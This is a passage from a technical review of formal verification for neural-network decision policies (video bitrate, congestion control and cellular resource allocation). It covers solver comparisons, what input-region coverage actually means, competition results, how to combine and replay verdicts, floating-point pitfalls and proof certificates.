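The ReLU counts, and the parameter counts for CMARS and Aurora, follow from the published layer sizes.

Aurora's designers used hyperbolic tangent units, which many verifiers can't handle. Zangooei and colleagues analysed a version retrained with ReLUs, which performs comparably. Faults in the retrained version are therefore not necessarily faults in the original.

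Each policy has the two monotonicity properties and one robustness property described earlier. The slack is at most 0.01 for every input that may change, which for CMARS is 1% of the range.

The tolerances are generous, so a proof rules out very large jumps but not moderate ones. With 30 allocation levels, the largest possible change is 29 levels, and the queries check only for changes of 16 or more. A policy that moves its allocation by 15 levels after a 1% change in its inputs would pass. Pensieve would also pass if it dropped from 4,300 to 1,850 kilobits per second, because that is only two levels.

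The three engines were Gurobi with a mixed-integer encoding on 28 threads, Marabou 2 in split-and-conquer mode, and α,β-CROWN with input splitting and output constraints. They ran on a 2.4 GHz Intel Xeon Silver 4314 processor. Zangooei and colleagues don't mention a GPU, which α,β-CROWN normally relies on, so α,β-CROWN's timeouts may understate its performance.

Only Gurobi and α,β-CROWN could run on Pensieve, because Marabou doesn't support slicing the input for the six separate first layers. Rewriting those layers as one large layer, with zero weights wherever a unit ignores an input, would probably have avoided the problem. Ladner and colleagues report that the designers of a competition benchmark on "two-level lattice" networks did much the same, stacking parallel paths into one fully connected network because many tools support only fully connected networks.

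### The worst case in hours

The largest job is checking the robustness property for a CMARS network with 30 levels. Its 210 queries could take one engine 35 hours, so three engines running one after another on one machine could take 105 hours, a little over four days.

Multiplying the number of queries by 600 seconds gives the worst case for checking all three properties of one network:

| Network | Queries | One engine | Every engine that can run it |
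|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 4 | 40 minutes | 2 hours |
| Pensieve | 24 | 4 hours | 8 hours |
| CMARS, 15 levels | 112 | 19 hours | 56 hours |
| CMARS, 30 levels | 420 | 70 hours | 210 hours |

These figures are for one set of weights and one input region. For Pensieve, Zangooei and colleagues also varied the weights and the region. Checking ten training checkpoints at three region sizes would raise Pensieve's worst case from 4 hours to 120 hours for a single engine.

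Actual running times are shorter, since a query stops as soon as it gets an answer. But an engine that settles 99% of the queries may still not prove any property, because a property holds only if all of its queries are infeasible. If each of the 210 queries had an independent 1% chance of timing out, there would be an 88% chance of at least one timeout. Real timeouts probably cluster on the same hard pairs of actions, which would make that chance lower.

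### What 60% coverage covers

Zangooei and colleagues express the size of the input region as a percentage of each feature's range. At 60% coverage, a feature that runs from a to b must stay in the middle 60% of its range, between a + 0.2(b − a) and b − 0.2(b − a).

The share of the whole input space is much smaller, as the earlier figure for Aurora showed. The table extends that calculation to other percentages and to Pensieve's 19 free inputs.

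| Coverage of each feature | Share of volume, 9 inputs | Share of volume, 19 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.0% | 0.006% |
| 70% | 4.0% | 0.11% |
| 80% | 13% | 1.4% |
| 90% | 39% | 14% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

To cover half the volume, the region would have to include about 93% of each of Aurora's features, or 96% of each of Pensieve's.

Zangooei and colleagues rightly conclude that symbolic properties give much broader coverage than point properties. If Aurora's features all ran from 0 to 1, a point property that allowed changes of 0.01 around one state would cover a box 0.02 wide in each dimension. The 60% region is 30 times as wide in each of nine dimensions, so its volume is 30⁹, or about 20 trillion, times as large. But the 60% applies to each feature's range separately, so the region covers only about a hundredth of Aurora's input space and less than a ten-thousandth of Pensieve's,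 even though "the property holds at 60% coverage" sounds like a statement about most of the space.

Trimming both ends of every range also removes the extreme states, which are often the ones that matter. For example, the buffer property for Pensieve exists because a nearly empty buffer is dangerous, but 60% coverage leaves out the lowest fifth of buffer levels, and 80% coverage leaves out the lowest tenth.

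Pensieve also takes the bitrate of the previous segment as an input. If its range is 300 to 4,300 kilobits per second, the 60% region runs from 1,100 to 3,500. That excludes three of the six possible bitrates (300, 750 and 4,300), so the proof doesn't cover any decision that follows a segment at the lowest or the highest quality.

Both percentages measure volume, but a deployed policy may spend nearly all its time in a small part of the input space. Whoever runs the policy can log the states it encounters and count how many fall inside the proved region. That count would be a better measure of a proof's practical value than either percentage.

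### Pensieve: region size, network size and training

For the throughput property, the two engines together settled most of Pensieve's queries at 60% to 80% coverage. The share of undecided queries grew as coverage approached 100%. The buffer and robustness properties followed the same pattern. Most answers at 60% and 80% were proofs, especially for the buffer property. Many more queries timed out at 100%, especially for robustness.

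Zangooei and colleagues attribute this to the exponential growth of the search space, but volume alone doesn't quite fit the pattern. With 19 inputs, widening the range from 60% to 80% multiplies the volume by about 240, and widening it from 80% to 100% by only about 70, yet timeouts rose more in the second step. One possible reason is the time limit. If a query's running time grows steadily from a second to a minute to an hour, only the last step shows up as a timeout. The policy may also behave less regularly near the edges of the range, where it had less training data.

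Some answers carry over from one region to another, which saves time. The 60% region lies inside the 80% region, which lies inside the full one, so a query that is infeasible on the full region is also infeasible on the smaller ones. A counterexample found at 60% is still valid at 100%, but a proof of infeasibility at 60% does not carry over to 100%.

The small network, whose hidden layers were half as wide, left about 45% fewer queries undecided than the large one, although their rewards during training were nearly identical. (In their discussion, Zangooei and colleagues write "up to 45%", so the average reduction may be smaller.) Halving the width adds no work at verification time, and here it seems not to have reduced video quality either. The comparison covers only two networks for one task, but it is easy to repeat for another policy by training a smaller version and checking whether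 the reward drops.

The verdicts also changed with training. Zangooei and colleagues saved the policy every 10,000 training steps, starting from random weights, and checked each version. Early versions of the large network violated the throughput property more often, and later versions gave more proofs. But a few violations remained in the last versions, and some queries that had been infeasible became feasible after more training. A proof therefore applies to only one set of weights, so any retraining requires running the queries again.

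The share of undecided queries also varied between versions of the same network on the same region. Zangooei and colleagues suggest that later versions, although better behaved, can have more complicated decision boundaries. If several late versions earn the same reward, it makes sense to check them all and deploy one whose queries the solvers can decide.

### How much a second engine adds

For about 60% of the resolved queries on the large Pensieve network, only one of the two engines found an answer, while the other timed out. On the small network, the figure was about 35%.

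On the large network, both engines settled 40% of the resolved queries, and the other 60% were each settled by only one of them. The two engines' misses therefore add up to 60%, so at least one engine missed 30% or more. Picking one engine at random would lose 30% of the answers on average. On the small network, the average loss would be about 17%.

A second engine therefore helps more on the harder network. This is plausible because any reasonable method can solve the easy queries, while solving a hard one depends on whether the engine's way of splitting happens to suit it.

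### CMARS: small networks and large jumps

The mixed-integer approach settled every query on the two-layer CMARS networks, and it was the only one of the three to do so.

One more layer of 32 units was enough to change that. On the three-layer networks, the mixed-integer solver timed out on some queries, and no engine was best at everything:

- With 15 levels, Marabou found up to 30% more violations than the mixed-integer solver.
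- With 30 levels, the mixed-integer solver found as many violations as Marabou and proved more queries infeasible.
- α,β-CROWN finished every query on the 30-level network. It proved a larger share infeasible than Marabou but reported fewer violations, so if all its answers were conclusive, the two tools must have contradicted each other somewhere.

The three-layer network with 15 levels had far more violations and undecided queries than the two-layer one, particularly for robustness. Both 30-level networks mostly satisfied the properties. Extra depth doesn't guarantee better behaviour, but with so few networks, chance differences in training could explain the results just as well as depth.

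The most striking counterexample is the jump from 3 units to 29 mentioned at the start, which comes from the two-layer network with 30 levels. The cell has few active devices, low resource use and no recent breach of the service agreement, so the group needs very little. An input change of at most 0.001, a tenth of the usual slack, still causes the jump, although the policy is meant to use as few units as possible.

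The argmax makes such a jump possible even if the network's outputs barely change. If the logits for levels 3 and 29 are almost equal and every level in between scores lower, a tiny change can switch the choice from one to the other. Nothing in the network's structure encodes that 29 is far from 3.

A second counterexample, from the two-layer network with 15 levels, involves more than a near tie, because the network is extremely steep between the two states. The queues are about half full, many devices are active and there have been some recent breaches. No input changes by more than 0.01, but the allocation falls from 9 units to 1 and the logit for 9 falls from 0.705 to −0.018. For the logit to drop by 0.72, the absolute values of its slopes with respect to the 19 inputs must add up to at least 72 somewhere between the two states.

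Zangooei and colleagues describe the counterexamples to the two monotonicity properties as corner cases that the training data seem to underrepresent, and they suggest adding such states to the training set. That looks sensible for the steep case. For the jump from 3 to 29, it might also help to replace the 30 separate logits with a single numerical output, which can skip the values in between only if it is steep.

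These states also show why trimming the region is risky. In the quiet cell, most features are close to zero. A region that keeps only the middle 60% of each feature would exclude any state with one feature below 0.2, so it would almost certainly miss this fault.

### Aurora: proofs on 4% of the space, violations on the rest

For Aurora, the verdict depended on both the region and the engine.

| Coverage | Mixed-integer | Marabou | α,β-CROWN |
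|---|---|---|---|
| 70%, all three properties | proved | proved | proved |
| 100%, all three properties | violated | undecided | undecided |

Only the mixed-integer solver found the violations on the full region. A user who had run just Marabou or α,β-CROWN would have seen three proofs on the smaller region and three timeouts on the full one, and might have assumed that the solver needed only a little more time to prove the properties there too.

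This result also makes it harder to choose an engine by network size. An Aurora pair has 512 ReLUs and a three-layer CMARS pair has 192, yet the mixed-integer solver settled every query on Aurora and timed out on CMARS. Aurora's queries have few output conditions and, on the full region, they have solutions. CMARS needs many queries with 28 or 58 inequalities each, and most of these queries are infeasible, at least on the 30-level networks.

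Each property stops holding somewhere between 70% and 100% coverage. Because the regions are nested, bisection can locate that point. Five rounds would narrow the gap from 30 percentage points to about one. With four queries per round, one engine would need at most 3 hours and 20 minutes, although a timeout at any step would leave the gap wider. The result would be a statement such as "no reversal within the middle 84% of each feature", which is more useful than either row of the table.

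### Comparisons of two runs in the verification competition

The NN4Sys benchmark in the yearly competition is a second source of evidence. It contains neural networks that perform tasks inside computer systems. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) lists twelve of them. Two are learned indexes, which predict where a database stores a record. Four estimate how many rows a database query will return, and six choose video bitrates, as Pensieve does. The 2026 edition has eleven, with one fewer for bitrates.

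For the row-count and bitrate networks, some instances check that the prediction error stays within bounds, and others check monotonicity, meaning that the larger of two inputs must produce the larger output. Monotonicity compares two runs and the outputs are numbers, so the check needs no fixed actions.

The competition reports leave the details of the pairing to the benchmark's own paper, but the file format shows some of them. The 2026 benchmark also comes in version 1.0 of the query language, which requires the two copies to be merged into a single file.

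NN4Sys had 194 instances in 2026 and a total time limit of six hours, or about 111 seconds per instance. The table shows how many instances each tool solved on NN4Sys and on the two aircraft benchmarks from the extended track, which also compare two runs. A dash means that Ladner and colleagues list no result for the tool.

| Tool | NN4Sys (194) | Aircraft, monotonicity (50) | Aircraft, two networks (50) |
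|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 194 | 50 | 50 |
| Vibecheck | 184 | 50 | 38 |
| PyRAT | 163 | 50 | 40 |
| NeuralSAT | 121 | – | – |
| n2v | 37 | – | – |
| NNV | 31 | 50 | – |
| SuperSimple | 26 | – | – |
| nnenum | 22 | – | – |
| CORA | – | 47 | 32 |

The NN4Sys totals combine monotonicity with error bounds, so the monotonicity score is certain only for α,β-CROWN, which solved everything. Vibecheck, which came second, is a new tool that two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code.

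α,β-CROWN's perfect score looks very different from its timeouts on Aurora, even though some NN4Sys networks have up to 37 million parameters. Several things favoured it here. It ran on a graphics processor. The tool's own team proposed the benchmark, and the rules let each team choose its tool's settings. The properties may also have been easier, since no tool found a violation in any of the 194 instances.

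In the aircraft monotonicity benchmark, by contrast, all 50 instances have a violation, and five tools each found at least 47 of them. In the benchmark with two networks, the number of proofs ranges from 28 for CORA to 46 for α,β-CROWN. Three of the four tools found all four violations, and PyRAT found none. On this small sample, finding violations in paired networks looks easier than proving their absence.

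Marabou doesn't appear in the table. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) ranked it third of eight tools in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, with NN4Sys among its benchmarks, but Marabou entered neither of the next two editions. Someone repeating the policy study today would have good reason to add PyRAT or Vibecheck, which both handle comparisons of two runs.

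### An order for the engines

It makes sense to look for violations first, since finding one is often easier than proving that none exists. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal competition entry, runs a gradient attack and then bounds the outputs without splitting. Across the regular track in 2026, it found 85% as many violations as the winner, α,β-CROWN (1,007 against 1,182), but completed only 27% as many proofs (544 against 1,982). Most of those problems are not about policies, and SuperSimple gave 14 wrong answers, so every violation needs to be replayed on the policy itself.

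A reasonable order for a set of fixed-action queries is:

1. Attack each query for a few seconds. If the only aim is a pass or fail, stop at the first confirmed violation.
2. Give each remaining query a short run on every engine, about 20 seconds each.
3. Give the queries that are still open a full-length run on one engine, and pass on only those that time out to the next.
4. Shrink or divide the region for whatever remains, and report which part is proved.

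The second step comes before any long run because the engines mostly solve different queries on hard networks. For the same reason, running a second engine for another 600 seconds is probably better than doubling the first engine's time limit, although Zangooei and colleagues tested only one limit.

For the third step, the mixed-integer solver should go first on a network with two small layers, where it settled every query, and on a policy with a numerical output, given the Aurora results. On larger networks with many actions, α,β-CROWN is the better first choice if a GPU is available, and it can run alongside the mixed-integer solver, which uses the CPU. Marabou should go last, and is useful mainly because it found violations on three-layer CMARS that the mixed-integer solver had missed.

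Attacking each of the 210 robustness queries for five seconds takes about 18 minutes. Running three engines on each query for 20 seconds per engine takes at most 3.5 hours. Even if these two steps settled no queries, they would add less than 4% to the 105-hour worst case.

If they settle 80% of the queries, the remaining 42 need at most 42 × 3 × 600 seconds, or 21 hours, on all three engines. The total is then just under 25 hours instead of 105. The 80% is an assumption, since the published text gives no distribution of running times.

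With a fixed budget of 12 hours, the first two steps would leave a little over eight, enough for 49 full-length runs, or 16 queries through all three engines. If 42 queries are still open, the user has to choose which to run. If the goal is a pass or fail, the best candidates are the queries where the attack came closest to a violation. A proof depends equally on every query, and the budget is too small to guarantee an answer, so it would be better to reduce the region immediately than to use the remaining hours on a full-range proof that probably won't finish.

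The choice of region also depends on the aim. The full range is the better starting point for finding violations, because trimming it can only remove them. For a proof, it is better to start with a region that contains most of the logged states and widen it while the queries still finish. Running each engine on its own machine cuts the wait from 105 hours to 35, but the total computing time stays the same.

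## Checking the combined verdict

When the engines stop, the user must combine their answers, up to one per query from each engine, into a single verdict. Checking robustness on a CMARS network with 30 levels takes 210 queries, which can produce as many as 630 answers.

### The rule for combining answers

It is easiest to combine the engines' answers to each query first. A query counts as feasible if any engine returned a counterexample that holds up when the policy is run on it. Failing that, it counts as infeasible if any engine proved it infeasible. Otherwise it is unknown. The verdict on the property then follows:

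- If at least one query is feasible, the property is violated, whatever the other answers are.
- If every query is infeasible, the property holds.
- In all other cases, the property is undecided.

A query counts as unknown if its run crashed or no engine ran it. It is also unknown if its only counterexample turned out to be wrong, because there may be a valid one elsewhere. Every query needs an entry. In Zangooei and colleagues' results chart for CMARS, Marabou's answers on the two-layer network with 30 levels add up to 205, 102 and 102, but the three properties have 210, 105 and 105 queries. Eleven queries are missing, so Marabou's answers alone could not have proved any of the three properties.

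A single real violation makes the combined verdict "violated". Zangooei and colleagues describe the 30-level networks as mostly compliant, but the mixed-integer solver reported at least one violation of every property on all four CMARS networks. If those violations are real, all 12 verdicts are "violated".

### What a partial result guarantees

If a query is infeasible, no allowed slack changes the policy's action from i to j anywhere in the region. This holds even if other queries are feasible or unknown.

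The toy policy violates monotonicity because the (high, mid) query is feasible, meaning a small rise in throughput can make the policy drop from high to mid. The (high, low) and (mid, low) queries are infeasible once strict inequalities exclude the tie at x = 2, so a small rise never makes it drop to low.

For Pensieve, three of the six invalid pairs are drops of exactly three levels (720p to 240p, 1080p to 360p and 1440p to 480p), and the other three are larger. If the engines rule out only the larger drops, they still prove the weaker property that the bitrate never falls by four or more levels.

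A specific partial guarantee can be easier for an engineer to act on than the verdict "violated". For the two-layer CMARS network with 30 levels, the mixed-integer solver ruled out 208 of the 210 robustness pairs. One of the remaining two must be the jump from 3 units to 29, and the other is almost certainly the reverse jump. So a change of at most 0.01 in the inputs never moves the allocation by 16 units or more, except between 3 and 29.

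Calling this network 99% safe would be misleading, because the share of pairs ruled out does not depend on how often the system visits the states where the remaining pairs occur.

Partial results can also prove the property for part of the region. If there are only two pairs, and one is ruled out for x up to 2.9 and the other for x from 1 upwards, the property holds for x between 1 and 2.9. The property is proved only where every pair is ruled out, so one pair that is hard to rule out can shrink the proved region a lot.

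A good report gives the region, the slack bounds, d and a checksum of the policy file. It also lists every pair with its answer, the engine that produced it and the time limit.

### Replaying a counterexample

A counterexample takes two runs of the policy to check:

1. Store x and the second input x′ in the number format that the deployed policy uses.
2. Check in exact arithmetic that x is in the region and that x′ − x is within the slack bounds.
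3. Run the deployed policy on both inputs, with its own preprocessing and tie-breaking. Use the original file, not the merged one.
4. Confirm that the two actions form an invalid pair. It doesn't have to be the pair in the query.
5. In each run, compare the highest logit with the second highest. A gap close to the size of the rounding errors means a tie.

The second step can fail because of rounding alone. The toy counterexample x = 3.1, s = 0.2 uses the largest slack allowed, but in single precision the nearest numbers to 3.1 and 3.3 are about 0.20000005 apart, just over the limit. This is likely to come up because solvers often return points on the edge of the allowed set. Moving x′ from 3.3 to 3.25 fixes the problem. The policy still drops from high to mid, and the gaps between the top two logits are 0.2 and 0.25, far larger than any rounding error.

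The test for ties may matter for the published CMARS results. On the two-layer network with 15 levels, the mixed-integer solver found 14 feasible queries for robustness, seven for the monotonicity property that forbids rises, and seven for the one that forbids falls. Both monotonicity properties use a special case of the robustness slack, so their 14 feasible pairs must be the same as the 14 for robustness. With 30 levels, the counts are two, one and one.

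Ties would produce this pattern, because the published queries use non-strict inequalities and a tie makes both directions feasible. Real violations could produce the same counts, so only replaying the counterexamples would show which occurred. In the two robustness counterexamples that Zangooei and colleagues describe in detail, the action does change, from 3 to 29 and from 9 to 1.

### Rules and wrong answers in the 2026 competition

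The 2026 verification competition allows no tolerance on a counterexample's inputs, but it has a separate class for outputs that miss their constraints by at most 0.0001. Ladner and colleagues explain that a tolerance on inputs would change the problem by widening the input region, whereas a valid counterexample near the boundary can give slightly different outputs in another implementation.

The organisers ignore the outputs a tool reports and recompute them with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, which makes borderline cases reproducible.

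Because of the 150-point penalty for wrong answers, guessing pays only for a tool that is right more than about 94% of the time.

Eight tools gave a total of 1,135 wrong answers in the regular track. That figure includes violations reported without a valid counterexample.

| Tool | Wrong answers | Solved instances |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 254 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 2,637 |
| nnenum | 58 | 1,378 |
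| SuperSimple | 14 | 1,551 |
| ACT | 10 | 1,558 |
| SobolBox | 2 | 559 |
| CORA | 1 | 1,776 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 3,164 |
| The other five tools | 0 | 11,503 |

The bug in Agate's counterexample writer accounts for part of its total. Excluding Agate, there were 180 wrong answers and 24,126 solved instances, or about one wrong answer in 135. The number of false proofs could be higher, since the organisers usually learn that a proof is false only when another tool finds a counterexample.

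### When two engines seem to disagree

Zangooei and colleagues write that α,β-CROWN "terminates on all queries" for the three-layer CMARS network with 30 levels, and that it found fewer violations than Marabou. If every run had ended in a definite answer, the two engines would have contradicted each other. Their chart gives these counts for robustness:

| Engine | Infeasible | Feasible | Unknown |
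|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou | 169 | 4 | 37 |
| Mixed-integer | 189 | 4 | 17 |
| α,β-CROWN | 186 | 2 | 22 |

α,β-CROWN left 22 robustness queries undecided, and another 11 for each monotonicity property. The sentence in the text is therefore wrong, or "terminates" includes runs that ended without an answer. The violations that α,β-CROWN missed could all be among its 22 unknowns, so the results do not show opposite verdicts on the same query. They don't rule them out either, because the paper gives totals and not the answer to each query. The models, properties and solver settings are public, so anyone can rerun the queries and compare the answers one by one.

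The chart also shows that, on the three-layer network with 15 levels, Marabou found 41 robustness violations and the mixed-integer solver found 24. The "up to 30% more" in the text must be a share of all 56 queries, since 41 is 71% more than 24.

If two engines contradict each other, replaying the counterexample can resolve the conflict. If it still violates the property, with a clear gap between the logits, the other engine's proof is wrong, and all of that engine's "infeasible" answers need a second check. If the gap is tiny, the engines may have treated a tie or a rounding error differently.

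### Wrong pair lists and solver bugs

A false proof leaves no input to replay, and the mistake may be outside the solver. If the pair list is wrong, a correct solver proves the wrong property. For example, an off-by-one error in d removes the smallest forbidden changes from the list, and a sign error in f replaces all the drops with rises.

Two quick tests catch most such mistakes. The first runs the policy on many random pairs of inputs, computes f directly from the two actions, and checks that the list classifies each pair the same way. The second runs the whole procedure on a policy with known answers. With strict inequalities or a small margin, the toy policy should give one feasible query and two infeasible ones.

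The same idea works for testing solvers. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 small networks to misclassify chosen inputs while resisting attacks everywhere else. They kept only the 206 planted counterexamples that strong attacks could not find. A tool that reports a proof for one of these cases must have a bug.

Three well-known tools have given false proofs. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT did so on networks with average-pooling layers, because both rely on the same bound-propagation library. The library computed bounds as if the pooling window always moved by its own width, and gave wrong bounds without warning when it didn't. The developers have since fixed this. The 2023 version of Marabou gave false proofs for networks with hyperbolic tangent units and for small vision transformers. Its developers suspect the link to an external solver, but the cause is unknown.

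These results suggest choosing a second engine that shares little code with the first, since α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT would both have given the same false proof. No tool gave a false proof on the fully connected ReLU networks, which are the ordinary kind for policies, although many of those runs ended without an answer.

The competition now uses this kind of test. Kaulen and colleagues describe a 2025 benchmark built from such networks, where every instance has a counterexample. The 2026 edition includes a benchmark of 100 logic formulas encoded as ReLU networks. Half of the formulas are satisfiable, and the right answer is known for each.

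### Rounding in the deployed policy

Even a correct proof usually describes a network that computes with exact real numbers, while the deployed policy rounds after every operation. Because of this rounding, the result can depend on the order of operations. Evaluated from left to right in single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, but 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, turned this into an attack. They gave a digit classifier extra units that compute sums like these and switch on a hidden fault when the result differs from the expected one. Changing only the batch size changed the order of the additions, so one of their networks, running in PyTorch on a graphics processor, was 98.11% accurate on batches of ten images and 0.11% accurate on single images.

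Each of the eight verifiers tested, some in several configurations, missed at least two of the four hidden faults. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic would not help, because these faults do not exist when the network is computed exactly.

Those networks were built to deceive a verifier, and the risk seems much smaller for networks trained in the usual way. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) looked for inputs where rounding breaks a robustness guarantee that holds in exact arithmetic. Three ordinary image classifiers had such inputs, but only for perturbations between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the usual perturbation sizes, a search found no certified test image that rounding made unsafe.

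Murray then added a bias of one million to each unit in the last hidden layer of the digit classifier and cancelled its effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic, this barely changes the network, and accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. But the large intermediate values magnified the rounding errors, and at least 24 of 9,549 certificates became false. A policy from an untrusted source therefore needs more care than one trained in-house.

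Murray's remedy is to calculate how far the rounded outputs can be from the exact ones and require that much extra room. The same approach works for fixed-action queries. Suppose each deployed logit is within e of its exact value throughout the region. If the deployed policy picks action i, logit i is at least as large as every other logit after rounding, so its exact value is at most 2e below any of them. The query should therefore require

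Lᵢ ≥ Lₜ − 2e for every other action t,

and the same for action j in the second run. If all the relaxed queries are infeasible, the proof also covers the deployed policy.

For (high, low) in the toy policy, the relaxed query stays infeasible as long as 2e is below 0.25. Single-precision errors in such a small network are about a millionth, far below this limit, so the proof holds. For (mid, low), any e above zero makes the query feasible, because rounding could cause a real but harmless drop very close to x = 2.

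Calculating e takes some work because e has to hold over the whole region and for every order of operations the deployment might use. Fixing the hardware, software version and batch size makes this easier.

### Proof certificates

Instead of trusting the solver, a user can have it output a proof that a simpler program can check. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes the usual format for solvers that combine case splits with linear programming. The proof is a tree in which each branching point is a case split, such as whether a ReLU is on or off. Each leaf has a list of multipliers showing that the linear constraints in that case contradict each other.

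The tree for the toy query (high, low) needs one split and two leaves. The output constraints are h1 − 4·h2 − 1.5 ≥ 0 and 1 − h1′ ≥ 0.

- If h1 is off, h1 = 0. Adding four times h2 ≥ 0 to the first constraint gives −1.5 ≥ 0, which is false.
- If h1 is on, h1 = x − 1. Adding the two output constraints, h1′ − (x + s − 1) ≥ 0, four times h2 ≥ 0, and s ≥ 0 cancels every variable and leaves −0.5 ≥ 0, which is also false.

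The checker only has to do these additions and confirm that the leaves cover every case. According to *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025), checking one leaf with exact fractions takes time proportional to the number of non-zero coefficients and the length of the numbers.

The main difficulty is the number of leaves. The size of Marabou's proofs depends heavily on the number of splits, which can grow exponentially with the number of neurons (*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, 2025). A monotonicity property for a 30-level CMARS network would need 105 proof trees.

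The checker has to be reliable too. Marabou's built-in checker is written in C++ and uses rounded arithmetic, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* acknowledges. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) reports the first checker for neural network proofs that is itself proved correct. Most tools still don't produce proofs, though the competition's organisers want to require them eventually.

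A certificate protects only against solver bugs. The checker will accept a proof built from the wrong pair list, and the proof applies to the network computed in exact arithmetic, so the list and the effects of rounding must still be checked.

### From one decision to many

Every verdict so far comes from comparing two single decisions. Even with a proof for CMARS with 30 levels, two successive input drifts of 0.01 can each move the allocation by 15 units, which together is enough to cover the whole range. The proof also does not establish which states the policy's actions lead the system into.

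Suppose the toy policy's action affects its next input: x rises by 0.3 after low, rises by 0.1 after mid, and falls by 0.4 after high. If x starts at 3.2, the policy keeps choosing mid, and after seven steps x reaches 3.9 and leaves the region. These decisions are all the same, so comparing them would reveal nothing. If x starts between 2 and 2.5, it never rises above 2.6, so it never reaches the fault at 3.17.

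The most direct way to check several steps is bounded model checking, which chains one copy of the policy per step, with a model of the system between consecutive copies. Ten steps of Aurora would need 2,560 ReLUs, and comparing two such runs would need 5,120. A related method, k-induction, can cover any number of steps by proving that k safe steps in a row always lead to another safe one. *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) applied bounded model checking to Aurora, Pensieve and the job scheduler DeepRM, and k-induction to the first two.

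Predicate abstraction avoids the long chain by grouping the states into a finite number of cells according to which of a chosen set of conditions they meet. A solver determines which cells can lead to which others in one step, and an ordinary graph search then looks for a path from the starting cell to a bad one. Suppose the toy system must never exceed 3.2. If that is the only condition, the safe cell contains 3.18, and mid leads from there to 3.28, so the method reports a possible failure. This is a false alarm for starts between 2 and 2.5. Adding the condition x ≤ 3 removes it, because no action leads from x ≤ 3 to a value above 3.

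The number of solver queries can grow quickly with the number of conditions, and every false alarm means adding another condition. Ten conditions give up to 1,024 cells and about a million ordered pairs of cells, and each pair may need a solver query that includes the policy.

An inductive invariant is a set of states that contains every starting state, contains no bad state, and can never be left in one step. For the toy system, x ≤ 3 is such a set. Proving this directly would require a query that contains both the policy and the system model, which can be too hard if the system is complicated. The proof can be decomposed into a part about the policy and a part about the system:

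- The policy never chooses low when x is between 2.7 and 3, and never chooses mid when x is between 2.9 and 3. These are two fixed-action queries on a single copy of the network.
- If x is at most 2.7, adding 0.3 keeps it at or below 3. If x is at most 2.9, adding 0.1 does too. High only lowers x. This part doesn't involve the network.

Each query is then easier than a paired one, but finding a suitable invariant and the intermediate limits (here 2.7 and 2.9) is difficult. The policy may not satisfy limits that are too strict, and the second part fails if they are too loose.

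All of these methods need a model of how the system responds to each action. The toy system's response is fixed, but a video player's throughput also depends on other people's traffic, so its model has to allow a range of responses. A wider range makes it harder to find an invariant that holds.
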